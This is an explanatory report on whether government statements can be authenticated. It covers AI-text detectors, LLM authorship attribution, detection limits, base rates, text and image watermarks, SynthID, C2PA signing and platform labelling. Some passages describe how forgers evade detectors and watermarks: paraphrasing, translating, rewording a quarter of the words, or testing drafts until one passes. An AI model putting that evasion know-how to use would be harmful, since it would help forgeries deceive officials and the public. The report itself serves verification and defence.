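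The detector classified 71 percent of these answers correctly, compared with 51 percent for always choosing the more common label. Some of its accuracy came from the length of the answers rather than a style of lying. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that used only length reached 56 percent. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent.

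The researchers made the second dataset by moving negations around in *New York Times* articles, using a small language model to pick the most plausible places to insert each "not" or "no". In a report on Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing for US education secretary, deleting a negation turned a statement that she did not know the difference between two measures of school performance into one that she did. The detector's accuracy rose from 53 percent with two changes per article to 65 percent with six, but no further with ten.

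The researchers also asked volunteers to judge about 100 examples from each dataset, and scored their answers on a scale that combines missed fakes with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. One volunteer, who saw only the text of the extended articles, scored 0.68, against the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look facts up, scored 0.84. With only one volunteer in each role, part of the gap may reflect differences between the two people, but one would expect looking facts up to help. For example, one of the study's questions about Argentina was whether Fernandez or an opponent of hers appealed for dialogue, which a reader can settle with a second news report but not from prose style.

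People did better than the detector on the articles with two reversals, scoring 0.74 against 0.53, though the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. The participants recognised 91 percent of the real articles but only 59 percent of the altered ones. In the altered articles they missed, the added negation had changed the meaning only 60 percent of the time, so a few of those articles may not have been false.

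Style was much more useful for telling whether a machine or a human had written the text, but the detector's high accuracy depended on training with examples from the particular generator. Without them, it still recognised wholly machine-written articles with 90 percent accuracy, but this fell to 51 percent when a machine had written a fifth of the article and 37 percent when it had written a single sentence. A forger who inserted one machine-written paragraph into a genuine ministry statement would have defeated a detector without that training.

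No one seems to have repeated the study directly with current models. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a later study, from 2023, that suggests a similar conclusion. In that study, fake-news detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, and also flagged real news that a language model had paraphrased. The detectors apparently treated signs of machine origin as signs of falsehood.

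The test would need a different design today, because current models know far more than Grover did. A current model might spot the error in the DeVos article by recalling the hearing, but such fact-checking from memory would fail on a statement about that morning's events, when a ministry most needs an answer.

### Testing whether a named person wrote a text

Authorship verification compares a disputed text with a named person's known writing to judge whether the same person wrote both. Programs typically count small features that writers rarely think about, such as common words and short sequences of letters. A forensic analyst may report the result as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 means the features found are 20 times as probable if the named person wrote the disputed text as if someone else did.

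In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name.

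Most authorship disputes involve less text than a novelist's books provide. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) tested methods on emails, with about 500 to 9,500 tokens (words or word fragments) on each side of the comparison. Its error scale starts at 0, which is perfect, and anything above 1 is misleading. The standard method's error fell below 0.005 in some cases with at least 3,500 tokens of known writing, or roughly 2,600 words. Two newly proposed methods had their lowest errors, 0.04 and 0.05, with 9,500 tokens on each side.

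In a test using *AuthBench* (2026), a collection of texts in many languages, one language model ranked texts by how likely they were to share an author with a given document. It put a correct match in its top five results for 54 percent of the longest documents but only 13.5 percent of short ones. Each man's part in the Macron-Burnham transcript is shorter than the shortest texts in the email test.

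Tests of whether authorship verification programs can detect machine imitations of an author have given conflicting results. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested established programs on imitations produced with several kinds of prompt. The programs rejected imitations nearly as often as ordinary texts by other people, and changing the prompt made little difference. They rejected imitation tweets with the most confidence, and with less confidence imitations of work emails from the energy company Enron, which are closer to official correspondence.

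But Gupta and Ishihara describe a 2025 study in which more elaborate attacks with open models got imitations past verification up to 78 percent of the time. The studies are compatible because the imitations that failed came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, prompted without any strategy for defeating the verifier. A careful forger can test drafts against a verification program and keep one that passes.

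Frontier models can now name some authors without any samples to compare. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55 percent of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. On recent public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25 percent. It does best on people with a lot of writing in its training data. That would include most heads of government, so it may seem reasonable to ask a chatbot whether a leaked memo is really by Macron.

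Relying on a language model to identify writers by their style would be risky, because the knowledge that lets a model recognise a writer also helps it imitate that writer. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they used, and had it write two comments in the style of each. They then had the same model attribute the comments to a writer. Among 166 accounts that the model had good knowledge of and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 74 (45 percent).

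The models also rely on subject matter, which a forger controls. Opus 5.5 could name one of the authors for 12 percent of papers from five keywords about each paper's topic. The title and abstract raised this to 53 percent, and the full text to 76 percent. A forged memo on French nuclear policy that repeats Macron's known positions gives a model many of the same cues as a real memo.

### Why official prose is a poor fit

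None of these tests used diplomatic letters or ministries' press releases, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the methods work on such documents. Authorship verification assumes that each text has one author with consistent writing habits. A speechwriter, a policy adviser and a lawyer may all work on a prime minister's speech, and a different speechwriter may write the next one. If the known samples come from one team and the disputed text from another, the program may reject a genuine speech.

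An analyst could instead treat the institution as the author and train a model on a foreign ministry's past releases, as Stropkay and colleagues did with novels. The model would measure how closely a text follows the ministry's house style. But press releases are public, so a forger can train on them too. A genuine statement on an unfamiliar subject, or from a new spokesman, might fit the house style less well than a competent forgery.

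Fixed formulas also make attribution harder because many governments use them. If "frank and constructive" appears in 60 percent of one ministry's releases and 50 percent of other ministries', finding it in a disputed text gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is almost no evidence that the ministry wrote it. A phrase found in 60 percent of the ministry's releases and 3 percent of everyone else's would give a ratio of 20. Such a phrase would help distinguish real releases from a careless forger's work, but a forger who had read a dozen of the ministry's releases could easily notice and copy it.

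Translation weakens both detectors and style analysis. When Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase Reddit comments, the share whose author Opus 5.5 named fell from 16.8 percent to 10.4 percent. Translation, as in the Macron-Burnham transcript, presumably removes even more of the author's style. If a ministry uses software to translate a genuine statement into English, a detector may correctly report that a machine wrote the English text, and readers may wrongly conclude that the statement is forged.

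The same confusion arises when officials draft with a language model. Drafting this way also makes the author harder to identify. In recent public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated, frontier models identified the reviewer only 1 to 4 percent of the time.

Style is more useful when an official normally writes alone and the reader knows that person's private messages, as did the people contacted by someone impersonating Susie Wiles. Such short texts would have been hard for a program to analyze, but private correspondence is much harder for a forger to study than a ministry's website.

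## Why content alone cannot show that a statement is official

A statement is official only if the government issued it, and the content alone can't show whether that happened. Suppose a foreign ministry's staff draft two statements on a ceasefire, and the minister publishes one and rejects the other. A hacker then steals the rejected draft and posts it as official. An analysis of the wording should find nothing wrong, because the ministry's own staff wrote the draft in their usual vocabulary and layout.

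The content of a statement usually provides some evidence of whether it is official, because few forgers have access to a ministry's drafts. The strength of that evidence depends on how governments use AI, how closely forgeries resemble genuine statements, how rare forgeries are, and how freely forgers can choose what to release.

### Origin and authenticity

Governments issue machine-made material and forgers sometimes use real footage, so there are real examples of every combination of origin and authenticity.

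| | Issued by the named source | Forged |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Netanyahu's café video, March 2026 | The false Vitali Klitschko's video calls to European mayors, June 2022 |
| Machine-made | Videos of Victoria Shi, the Ukrainian foreign ministry's AI spokesperson, from May 2024 | The video of Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, March 2022 |

A perfect detector of machine-made content would flag both items in the bottom row and neither in the top row. Anyone who used it to test authenticity would wrongly reject Shi and accept Klitschko. Real detectors can also get the origin wrong. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), an article for the news agency AFP, reports that conspiracy theorists cited a tool that rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools gave the opposite result.

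The callers who impersonated Klitschko apparently replayed a real interview and needed no AI. Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, was so convinced that he issued a press release about the conversation, as Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*. Asking the real mayor's side settled the matter. Ukrainian officials confirmed that Berlin's mayor had not spoken to Klitschko, and two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022).

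Ukraine's foreign ministry announced that its spokesperson Victoria Shi was AI-generated. It said people would write and verify her statements and AI would help only with the visual part, according to Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024). The singer Rosalie Nombre agreed to let the ministry use her voice and likeness, Kyiv Post reported. A good deepfake detector should flag every genuine video of Shi, so it cannot help viewers spot a forged one. The ministry puts a QR code in each video that links to the same statement on its website, as The Odessa Journal explains. A forger could copy a genuine code onto a new video, so viewers also need to check that the words in the video match the statement on the website.

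Official text is also partly machine-written. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15,919 press releases by United Nations country teams and estimated that language models had written or modified 13.7 percent of the text by the third quarter of 2024, up from 3.1 percent in early 2023.

The more governments use language models, the less a machine origin suggests forgery, however accurate the detector. Suppose forgers write all their statements with a model and a ministry writes one in ten that way. A correct finding that a statement is machine-written then multiplies the odds of forgery by ten. If the ministry writes half its statements with a model, the finding only doubles the odds, and if it writes all of them that way, the finding is no evidence of forgery.

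Whether a statement is official is a separate question from whether it is true, as two official posts from 2026 show. In January the White House posted an altered photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest in Minnesota, which showed her in tears. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had already posted the original, in which Armstrong's expression is neutral, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. Chopra writes that AFP found the picture was very likely AI-generated, though the children's deaths were real.

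Two people can look at the same pixels and reach different conclusions because only one of them can verify the file's history, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to check images and video.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that there is a mathematical limit even on the narrower question of whether a machine or a human wrote a text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If the best test flags 50 percent of machine texts and 30 percent of human ones, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

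A detector's true positive rate therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates gives a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The 1/2 is what guessing achieves, and TV is the advantage that the difference between the sources allows. The last term is subtracted because a detector can't catch more than 100 percent of fakes, so it can't gain the full advantage when its false positive rate is high. With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and with a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

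| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

A detector at that limit, with an AUROC of 0.875, would miss about half of the machine-written texts if its users could tolerate only 1 percent false positives.

The theorem severely limits detection only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. To test this, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label, and compared the resulting patterns with those in human text. The patterns from larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to the human ones. But these were small models from 2019, and the grouping discarded most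 of the information in the text.

Later results for ordinary English prose don't fit the assumption well. TV is the largest gap any detector can achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so the gap for any one detector sets a minimum for TV. Pangram caught about 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and flagged almost no human ones, which implies a TV of at least about 0.97 for texts like those. Its results on imitations of particular authors imply at least about 0.9. Poor results are harder to interpret. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, so a detector may do badly because the texts are alike or because it is a bad detector.

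However, the theorem applies to any two sources, including a ministry's genuine statements and a forger's imitations of them. The total variation distance between these two matters more for authenticity than the distance between human and AI text, and it could be much smaller. If the press office and the forger both give the same model the same sample statements, the results may hardly differ in style, leaving only their content to distinguish them. No published test of detectors measures this distance.

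### Why a campaign is easier to detect than a page

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time. With several independent samples from the same source, the best detector can do much better for any nonzero total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

Suppose, as before, that the best test flags 50 percent of machine texts and 30 percent of human ones. Its result on one text is weak evidence, but counting its flags across many texts gives stronger evidence. Among 100 texts, the test should flag about 50 if a machine wrote them all and about 30 if people did. An analyst who attributed the texts to a machine when the test flagged more than 40, and to people otherwise, would be right about 98 percent of the time.

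Chakraborty and colleagues derive a number of samples, *n*, that is enough to reach a target AUROC:

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − target)) / TV²

For a target of 0.95 and a TV of 0.2, this gives 3.69 / 0.04, or 93 samples after rounding up. Halving TV quadruples the number of samples needed. The formula gives a conservative estimate, and about 30 texts would be enough in the counting example.

The researchers also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. The theory predicts an increase, but under the usual statistical assumptions a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the way the researchers built the pairs or trained the classifier on them may have contributed.

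An investigator with a whole campaign's output may therefore be able to show that a machine wrote it, even if no single item is enough to prove it. The French agency LKM's false news sites published at least 8,913 articles, far more than the formula requires. The UN study also relied on having many texts, estimating the machine-written share of thousands of press releases without identifying which ones a model had helped to write.

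A one-page document may contain 30 sentences, but sentences by one author on one subject are not independent samples, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection takes more samples when they are dependent. The Macron-Burnham transcript was a single text of about 550 words. Even if investigators could link it to a large body of machine-written propaganda, they would learn little about how the transcript itself was produced, because a campaign can mix machine-written articles with stolen papers and forgeries typed by hand. Technical and behavioural traces are often better evidence of who made it.

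### Rare fakes and false alarms

Suppose a platform screens a million posts that carry governments' names, and 100 of them are fakes. Its detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine posts. It would then flag 95 fakes and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine posts, so more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

The detector is much more useful to someone who checks only suspicious items. In the table, the detector and the 100 fakes stay the same, and only the number of genuine items changes.

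| Items checked | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 200 | 95 | 1 | 99% |

This detector is 95 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine item, so a flag always multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 95. Odds of 1 to 9,999 rise to only about 1 to 105, while even odds rise to 95 to 1.

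The share of content that is fake varies enormously in real use. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. That share must have risen since, but it is surely still far below the share in most tests. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79 percent of the images were fake, which inflated the scores of two freely available detectors that called almost everything fake.

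Checking only suspicious items may raise the false positive rate above 1 percent, because genuine items often look suspicious for the same reasons that detectors flag them, such as heavy compression or odd lighting. If the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of the genuine items, roughly the rate for the best commercial video detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the batch of 200 produces 20 false alarms instead of one. A detector with that error rate is still useful, but it is a poor basis for calling a foreign minister's statement a forgery.

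Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not separate forgeries from official posts, because governments can use language models too. If they had drafted a tenth of the genuine posts with one, the detector would correctly flag those 99,990 posts as machine-written, along with at most 100 forgeries. About 999 of every 1,000 flagged posts would be authentic.

### The forger chooses what to release

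Researchers usually test detectors on every item a generator produces, or on a random sample, but a forger can publish only the items that pass. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes in such a test, and the forger can run drafts through it before publishing. If each draft has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, 14 drafts give the forger a slightly better than even chance of finding one that passes, and 50 drafts give a 92 percent chance.

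In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, an attacker who repeatedly paraphrased machine-written text evaded detection much more often by using the version with the lowest detection score than by using the latest one.

The calculation assumes that drafts escape detection independently. This overstates the forger's chances if a detector responds to something in all of a model's writing, because later drafts would then be caught for the same reason as the first. Pangram caught all 297 of the plain machine texts in Epoch AI's test, so a forger who only asked for more drafts of the same kind would probably fail. Asking for an imitation, changing models or rewriting by hand would work better. A ministry could also keep its detector secret so that forgers couldn't test drafts against it, though they could practise on commercial detectors with similar weaknesses. Updated detectors may eventually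 catch a forgery that passed at first, but the Macron-Burnham transcript reached a diplomatic meeting in only three days.

Forgers can also try several targets and need to fool only one. The fake Klitschko spoke to at least four mayors. The mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Budapest became suspicious, but Vienna's mayor, Michael Ludwig, did not, and the city issued an official press release about the call.

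People who want to discredit a genuine video can also choose among detectors. Suppose they run it through ten tools, each of which wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos. If the tools' errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will call the video fake. The chance is probably lower in practice because real tools share some weaknesses. But readers who see only the screenshot of a 96.9 percent score don't know how many other tools passed the video.

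### What content analysis does well

Content analysis is most useful for deciding what to check first. In the example with a million posts, the detector flags 10,094, including 95 of the 100 fakes. At ten minutes per post, checking the flagged posts takes about 1,700 hours, or about a month for a dozen reviewers, while checking all million would take about 167,000 hours. Jia and colleagues also consider that a score may be good enough for setting priorities but far too weak for a public accusation. The main drawback is that reviewers will probably never look at the five fakes the detector missed, which may include the most carefully made ones.

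Content is good evidence that two items have a common source. The Medium and Telegraph copies of the Macron-Burnham transcript share the mistakes that h.ua reported, so one copy must come from the other or both from an earlier file. This holds whether a person or a machine wrote the text. If investigators later prove that one item in such a group is forged, they have good reason to suspect the others.

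Content is most useful as evidence when it contradicts known facts. A decree that cites a law passed after its supposed date can't be genuine as it stands. Less decisive contradictions can still give an official reason to stop and check. The impersonator of Klitschko asked Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, to let him speak Russian through an interpreter, although the real Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German.

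An investigator can use a contradiction only if there is something to compare the item with. On 13 March 2026, an X account called "The Kremlin" shared what looked like a screenshot of a post by the Israeli prime minister's office. The post said that efforts were under way to reach Netanyahu, which was plausible enough wording for an office in a crisis. Tuquero found that the office's real account had posted that day about a national security announcement and not about Netanyahu's condition. The office could in theory have deleted the post, but no one seems to have captured a second copy, even though the screenshot showed 105,000 views.

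Apparent contradictions can also mislead. An X post with nearly five million views presented what looked like a sixth finger on Netanyahu's hand as a sign of AI, but according to the forensic researchers Chopra cites, it was a trick of the light on his palm. And a careful forger may produce a text without contradictions.

Content can occasionally be evidence that a document is authentic. If a leaked memo correctly describes a surprising decision that the government announces a week later, its writer probably had inside information. But the writer may have altered the rest of the memo, and a leaked draft is not an official statement.

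### What would have to change

Pessimism about detecting machine origin depends on conditions that often don't hold. Forgeries may stay easy to distinguish from genuine statements, as most undisguised machine-written English still is. Investigators may have hundreds of items from one source, or a short list of suspects instead of a million posts. They may also have a detector that forgers cannot test drafts against. If all of this is true, the detector's alarm can be strong evidence that a machine made the item.

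Screening every post is harder. If one post in 10,000 is fake and a detector catches 95 percent of fakes, it must wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 genuine posts for half its alarms to be correct. The best text detectors may be approaching that rate in English, but video detectors are far from it. In one test, the text detector Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written texts, though a test of that size cannot confirm such a low rate.

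Knowing whether AI produced a statement would show whether it is official only if governments stopped using AI in official material and every forger used it. For now, press offices are adopting language models, and forgers can still type a memo or replay an old interview.

Analysts could try to recognise a ministry's style, but that would work only if no forger could imitate it and no one could steal or alter a genuine draft. The remaining option is for the ministry to add something that only it can produce, such as a digital signature. To check a signature, a reader needs the ministry's public key from a source they trust, which is evidence from outside the content.

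## Watermarks, signed records and official channels in use

If readers cannot tell from a statement's wording whether a ministry issued it, they can look for evidence that someone deliberately supplied. The maker of an AI tool may have watermarked its output, or the publisher may have attached a signed provenance record to the file. The ministry may also confirm or deny the statement through a channel readers already trust. A watermark is evidence only of origin, while a signature or confirmation can be evidence of authenticity. These methods depend on toolmakers, platforms and governments, whose cooperation has so far been patchy.

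### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that changes how a language model picks each word. (Strictly, the model picks tokens, which are words or word fragments.) It works as follows:

1. The program feeds the previous word into a fixed formula, and the result sets the starting point of a random number generator.
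2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list, which holds a share γ of all the words, and a "red" list of the rest.
3. The program raises the score of every green word by a constant, and the model then picks a word as usual.
4. The program makes a new split for the next word.

With the constant set to 2, as in the paper's main example, the odds of the model choosing a green word over a red one increase by a factor of about 7.4. If "talks" and "discussions" would otherwise be equally likely, and only "talks" is green, the model will choose "talks" 88 percent of the time. Readers won't notice, because both words fit. After "Barack", however, the model will almost certainly write "Obama" whichever list the name is on, so predictable words carry very little of the watermark.

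The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the same formula to recreate the lists, then counts the green words. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green words about as often as chance predicts. If G of the T words in a text are green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a z-score above 4 as a detection. Text without a watermark should score that high only about three times in 100,000.

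Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word press release contains 130 green words. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 4.2 and the detector reports a watermark. A 25-word text message with 16 green words has almost the same green share, 64 percent instead of 65, but chance would give 12.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so z is only 1.4. About one in nine unmarked messages of that length would contain at least 16 green words. The message would need 23 green words to pass the threshold.

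If 65 percent of its words are green, a text passes the threshold at about 178 words. The Macron-Burnham transcript, at about 550 words, would have scored around 7 if a watermarking model had written it and nobody had edited it much. The text messages that impostors send to officials are usually far too short to pass.

In the researchers' own test, the detector caught 98.4 percent of 200-token passages that a small model had written from news-like prompts. Most of the passages it missed allowed little choice of words, including near-copies of human text that the model had memorised. Communiqués use many fixed phrases, so they would probably carry a weaker watermark than ordinary news.

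Repetition can cause false alarms in watermark detection. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name 20 times adds 20 green words to the count. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of words only once, which would matter for a sanctions decree that names the same country in every paragraph.

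Ordinary detectors can only be as accurate as the differences between machine and human writing allow. A watermark deliberately adds a difference, so it could identify a marked model's text even if the model otherwise wrote exactly like a ministry's press office.

### Text watermarks in use

AI companies began marking text widely only in the second half of 2026, mainly because of EU law. For Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August, Anthropic marks text worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Google has built its watermarking system, SynthID, into its Gemini models and released the text version for others to use (InfoQ, 2026).

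OpenAI followed in October with a watermark called textGrain, which was due to reach ChatGPT users in the EU within weeks. Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface can switch it on anywhere in the world, but it is off unless they do. Someone who drafts a forged letter in ChatGPT outside the EU therefore gets unmarked text by default.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its watermark detector. Set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent. Translation also weakens the watermark,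 so a forger who publishes in translation, as with the Macron-Burnham transcript, may remove most of it unintentionally.

These results are worse than those of the best ordinary detectors on undisguised English prose, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different texts. For a short, unedited English statement, an analyst would at present probably learn more from Pangram than from OpenAI's watermark. OpenAI could also choose a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more watermarks. Among 100,000 unmarked statements, a 1 percent error rate gives 1,000 false alarms, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold should give about three.

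Few people can run these checks. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use its text detector, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic gives access to eligible regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, among others. A newsroom with a suspicious letter might have to apply to several companies, each of which could check only for text from its own models.

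A positive result may also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic warns that its mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Axios points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy up a release could add the mark to it.

Failing to find a watermark reveals very little about whether a model wrote the text. A person may have written it, an editor may have reworded a model's output, or the text may be too short for a watermark to be detected. The writer may also have used a model that adds no watermark. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer controls how it picks words, so no company can ensure that its output is watermarked.

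### SynthID in pictures and sound

Watermarks are more practical in images, video and audio than in text, because a picture has millions of pixels in which to hide a signal and viewers tolerate small changes to them. SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the most widely shared system. One program hides the signal when the generator makes the file, and a matching program looks for it later. The signal is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026).

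OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 7 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public worldwide. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that the detector recognises media from Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and can show which part of a partly edited image carries the watermark. Google's services handle over a million such checks a day.

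For a fact-checker, one tool that covers several companies is an improvement over applying to each of them. But the SynthID Detector finds only marks that Google and its partners have added, and most open-source generators don't take part. If someone cloned a minister's voice with a tool from a company outside the scheme, the Detector would give the same result as for a real recording. OpenAI's own checking tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal.

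### The Homeland Security memo

On 17 November 2026, an X user posted a picture of what looked like a memo from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US Department of Homeland Security. According to the memo, Apple's iOS 27 update made iPhones transcribe nearby conversations and send the transcripts to Apple for advertising, and staff were to turn off a feature called Live Listen. Apple had an outage the same day, which may have helped the post spread.

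Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27* (2026), published the next day, describes checking the picture with four tools. Three analyzed its content. Pangram's image detector rated it very likely AI-generated, Sightengine gave a 98 percent likelihood that it contained AI, and ZeroGPT put the chance that the document was authentic at 1 percent. The fourth, the SynthID reader, looks for a watermark and returned the result "made or edited with OpenAI".

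The SynthID result is the best evidence of the four. A picture that had never passed through a participating company's software should very rarely contain the mark, and the result also identifies the company, unlike a detector's percentage. The other three results agreed, but they may depend on the same features of the image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

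Lead Stories concluded that the memo was not authentic, which is probably right, but all four results concern only the origin of the image. "Made or edited" could describe either an invented memo or a real one that a leaker had ChatGPT clean up or reformat, perhaps to remove marks that could identify the leaker's copy. ZeroGPT's 1 percent doesn't rule out the second possibility, since the program analyzed only the image and had no access to the department's files.

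The department could have said directly whether the memo was authentic. Lead Stories had asked both the department and Apple for comment but had no reply when it published. Whether the memo's claim about iPhones is true is a separate question, which Apple or an independent security researcher could answer without knowing who wrote the memo.

In this case the forger, if there was one, used a popular commercial tool and posted the result with its watermark intact. But the user in Bangui who forged defence ministry papers from original design files could have produced a page with no AI-generated image, and so no image watermark.

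### Signing and checking a file with C2PA

A watermark can reveal which company's tool made a picture, while a provenance record can name the institution that published it. The main standard for provenance records, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A paper published by the U.S. Department of Defense said the specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144.

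A ministry that wanted to sign a video of its minister would proceed roughly like this:

1. The ministry gets a certificate from an authority that checks its identity. The certificate links the ministry's name to a public key, a number anyone may know. The ministry keeps the matching private key secret.
2. Its software writes down facts about the video, such as when and with what program someone made it, what cuts they made, and whether AI generated any of it.
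3. The software computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one frame.
4. The software uses the private key to sign the facts and the hash together, ideally adds a time stamp from an independent service, and stores the result in the file.

A viewer's software then reverses the process:

1. It computes the hash again. If the result differs from the signed one, someone has changed the video since the signing.
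2. It uses the public key to check that the holder of the private key made the signature.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and that nobody has revoked it.
4. It shows the signer's name and the history of edits, and the viewer decides whether that signer is the right one.

The viewer's decision matters because the signer is often the company that made the software. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, gives a sample result for an image whose signature is "trusted" and whose issuer is "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". That is good evidence that the image came from OpenAI's software, but it doesn't show at all whether a government approved it. The SynthID check in the same sample finds no watermark, but a valid signature remains valid without one.

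Signed records can also support genuine footage. A C2PA white paper (2026) covers their use in labelling non-synthetic content as well as AI-generated content. If Benjamin Netanyahu's staff had filmed his café visit with a camera that signed its recordings, sceptics could have checked that the file came from that camera and that nobody had edited it, instead of relying only on detectors that gave conflicting percentages.

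A signature check is reliable only if the signing equipment works properly and the keys stay secret. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image authentication service after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. The company later revoked the certificates it had issued. Someone who stole a ministry's private key could sign forgeries until somebody noticed.

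A valid signature doesn't make the content true. The White House could have signed the altered photograph it posted of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, and the record would have correctly shown that the White House issued it. The software the staff used and what they chose to record would have determined whether the record also disclosed the alteration.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see a video on a social network, often as a copy of a copy. A signed record is metadata, and OpenAI notes that it can be lost when someone uploads the file, changes its format or takes a screenshot. Even if the record survives, it helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them the result.

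In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether five platforms labelled AI-generated content as they had promised. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

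Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. Some failures began with the generators. Meta, for example, sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai service.

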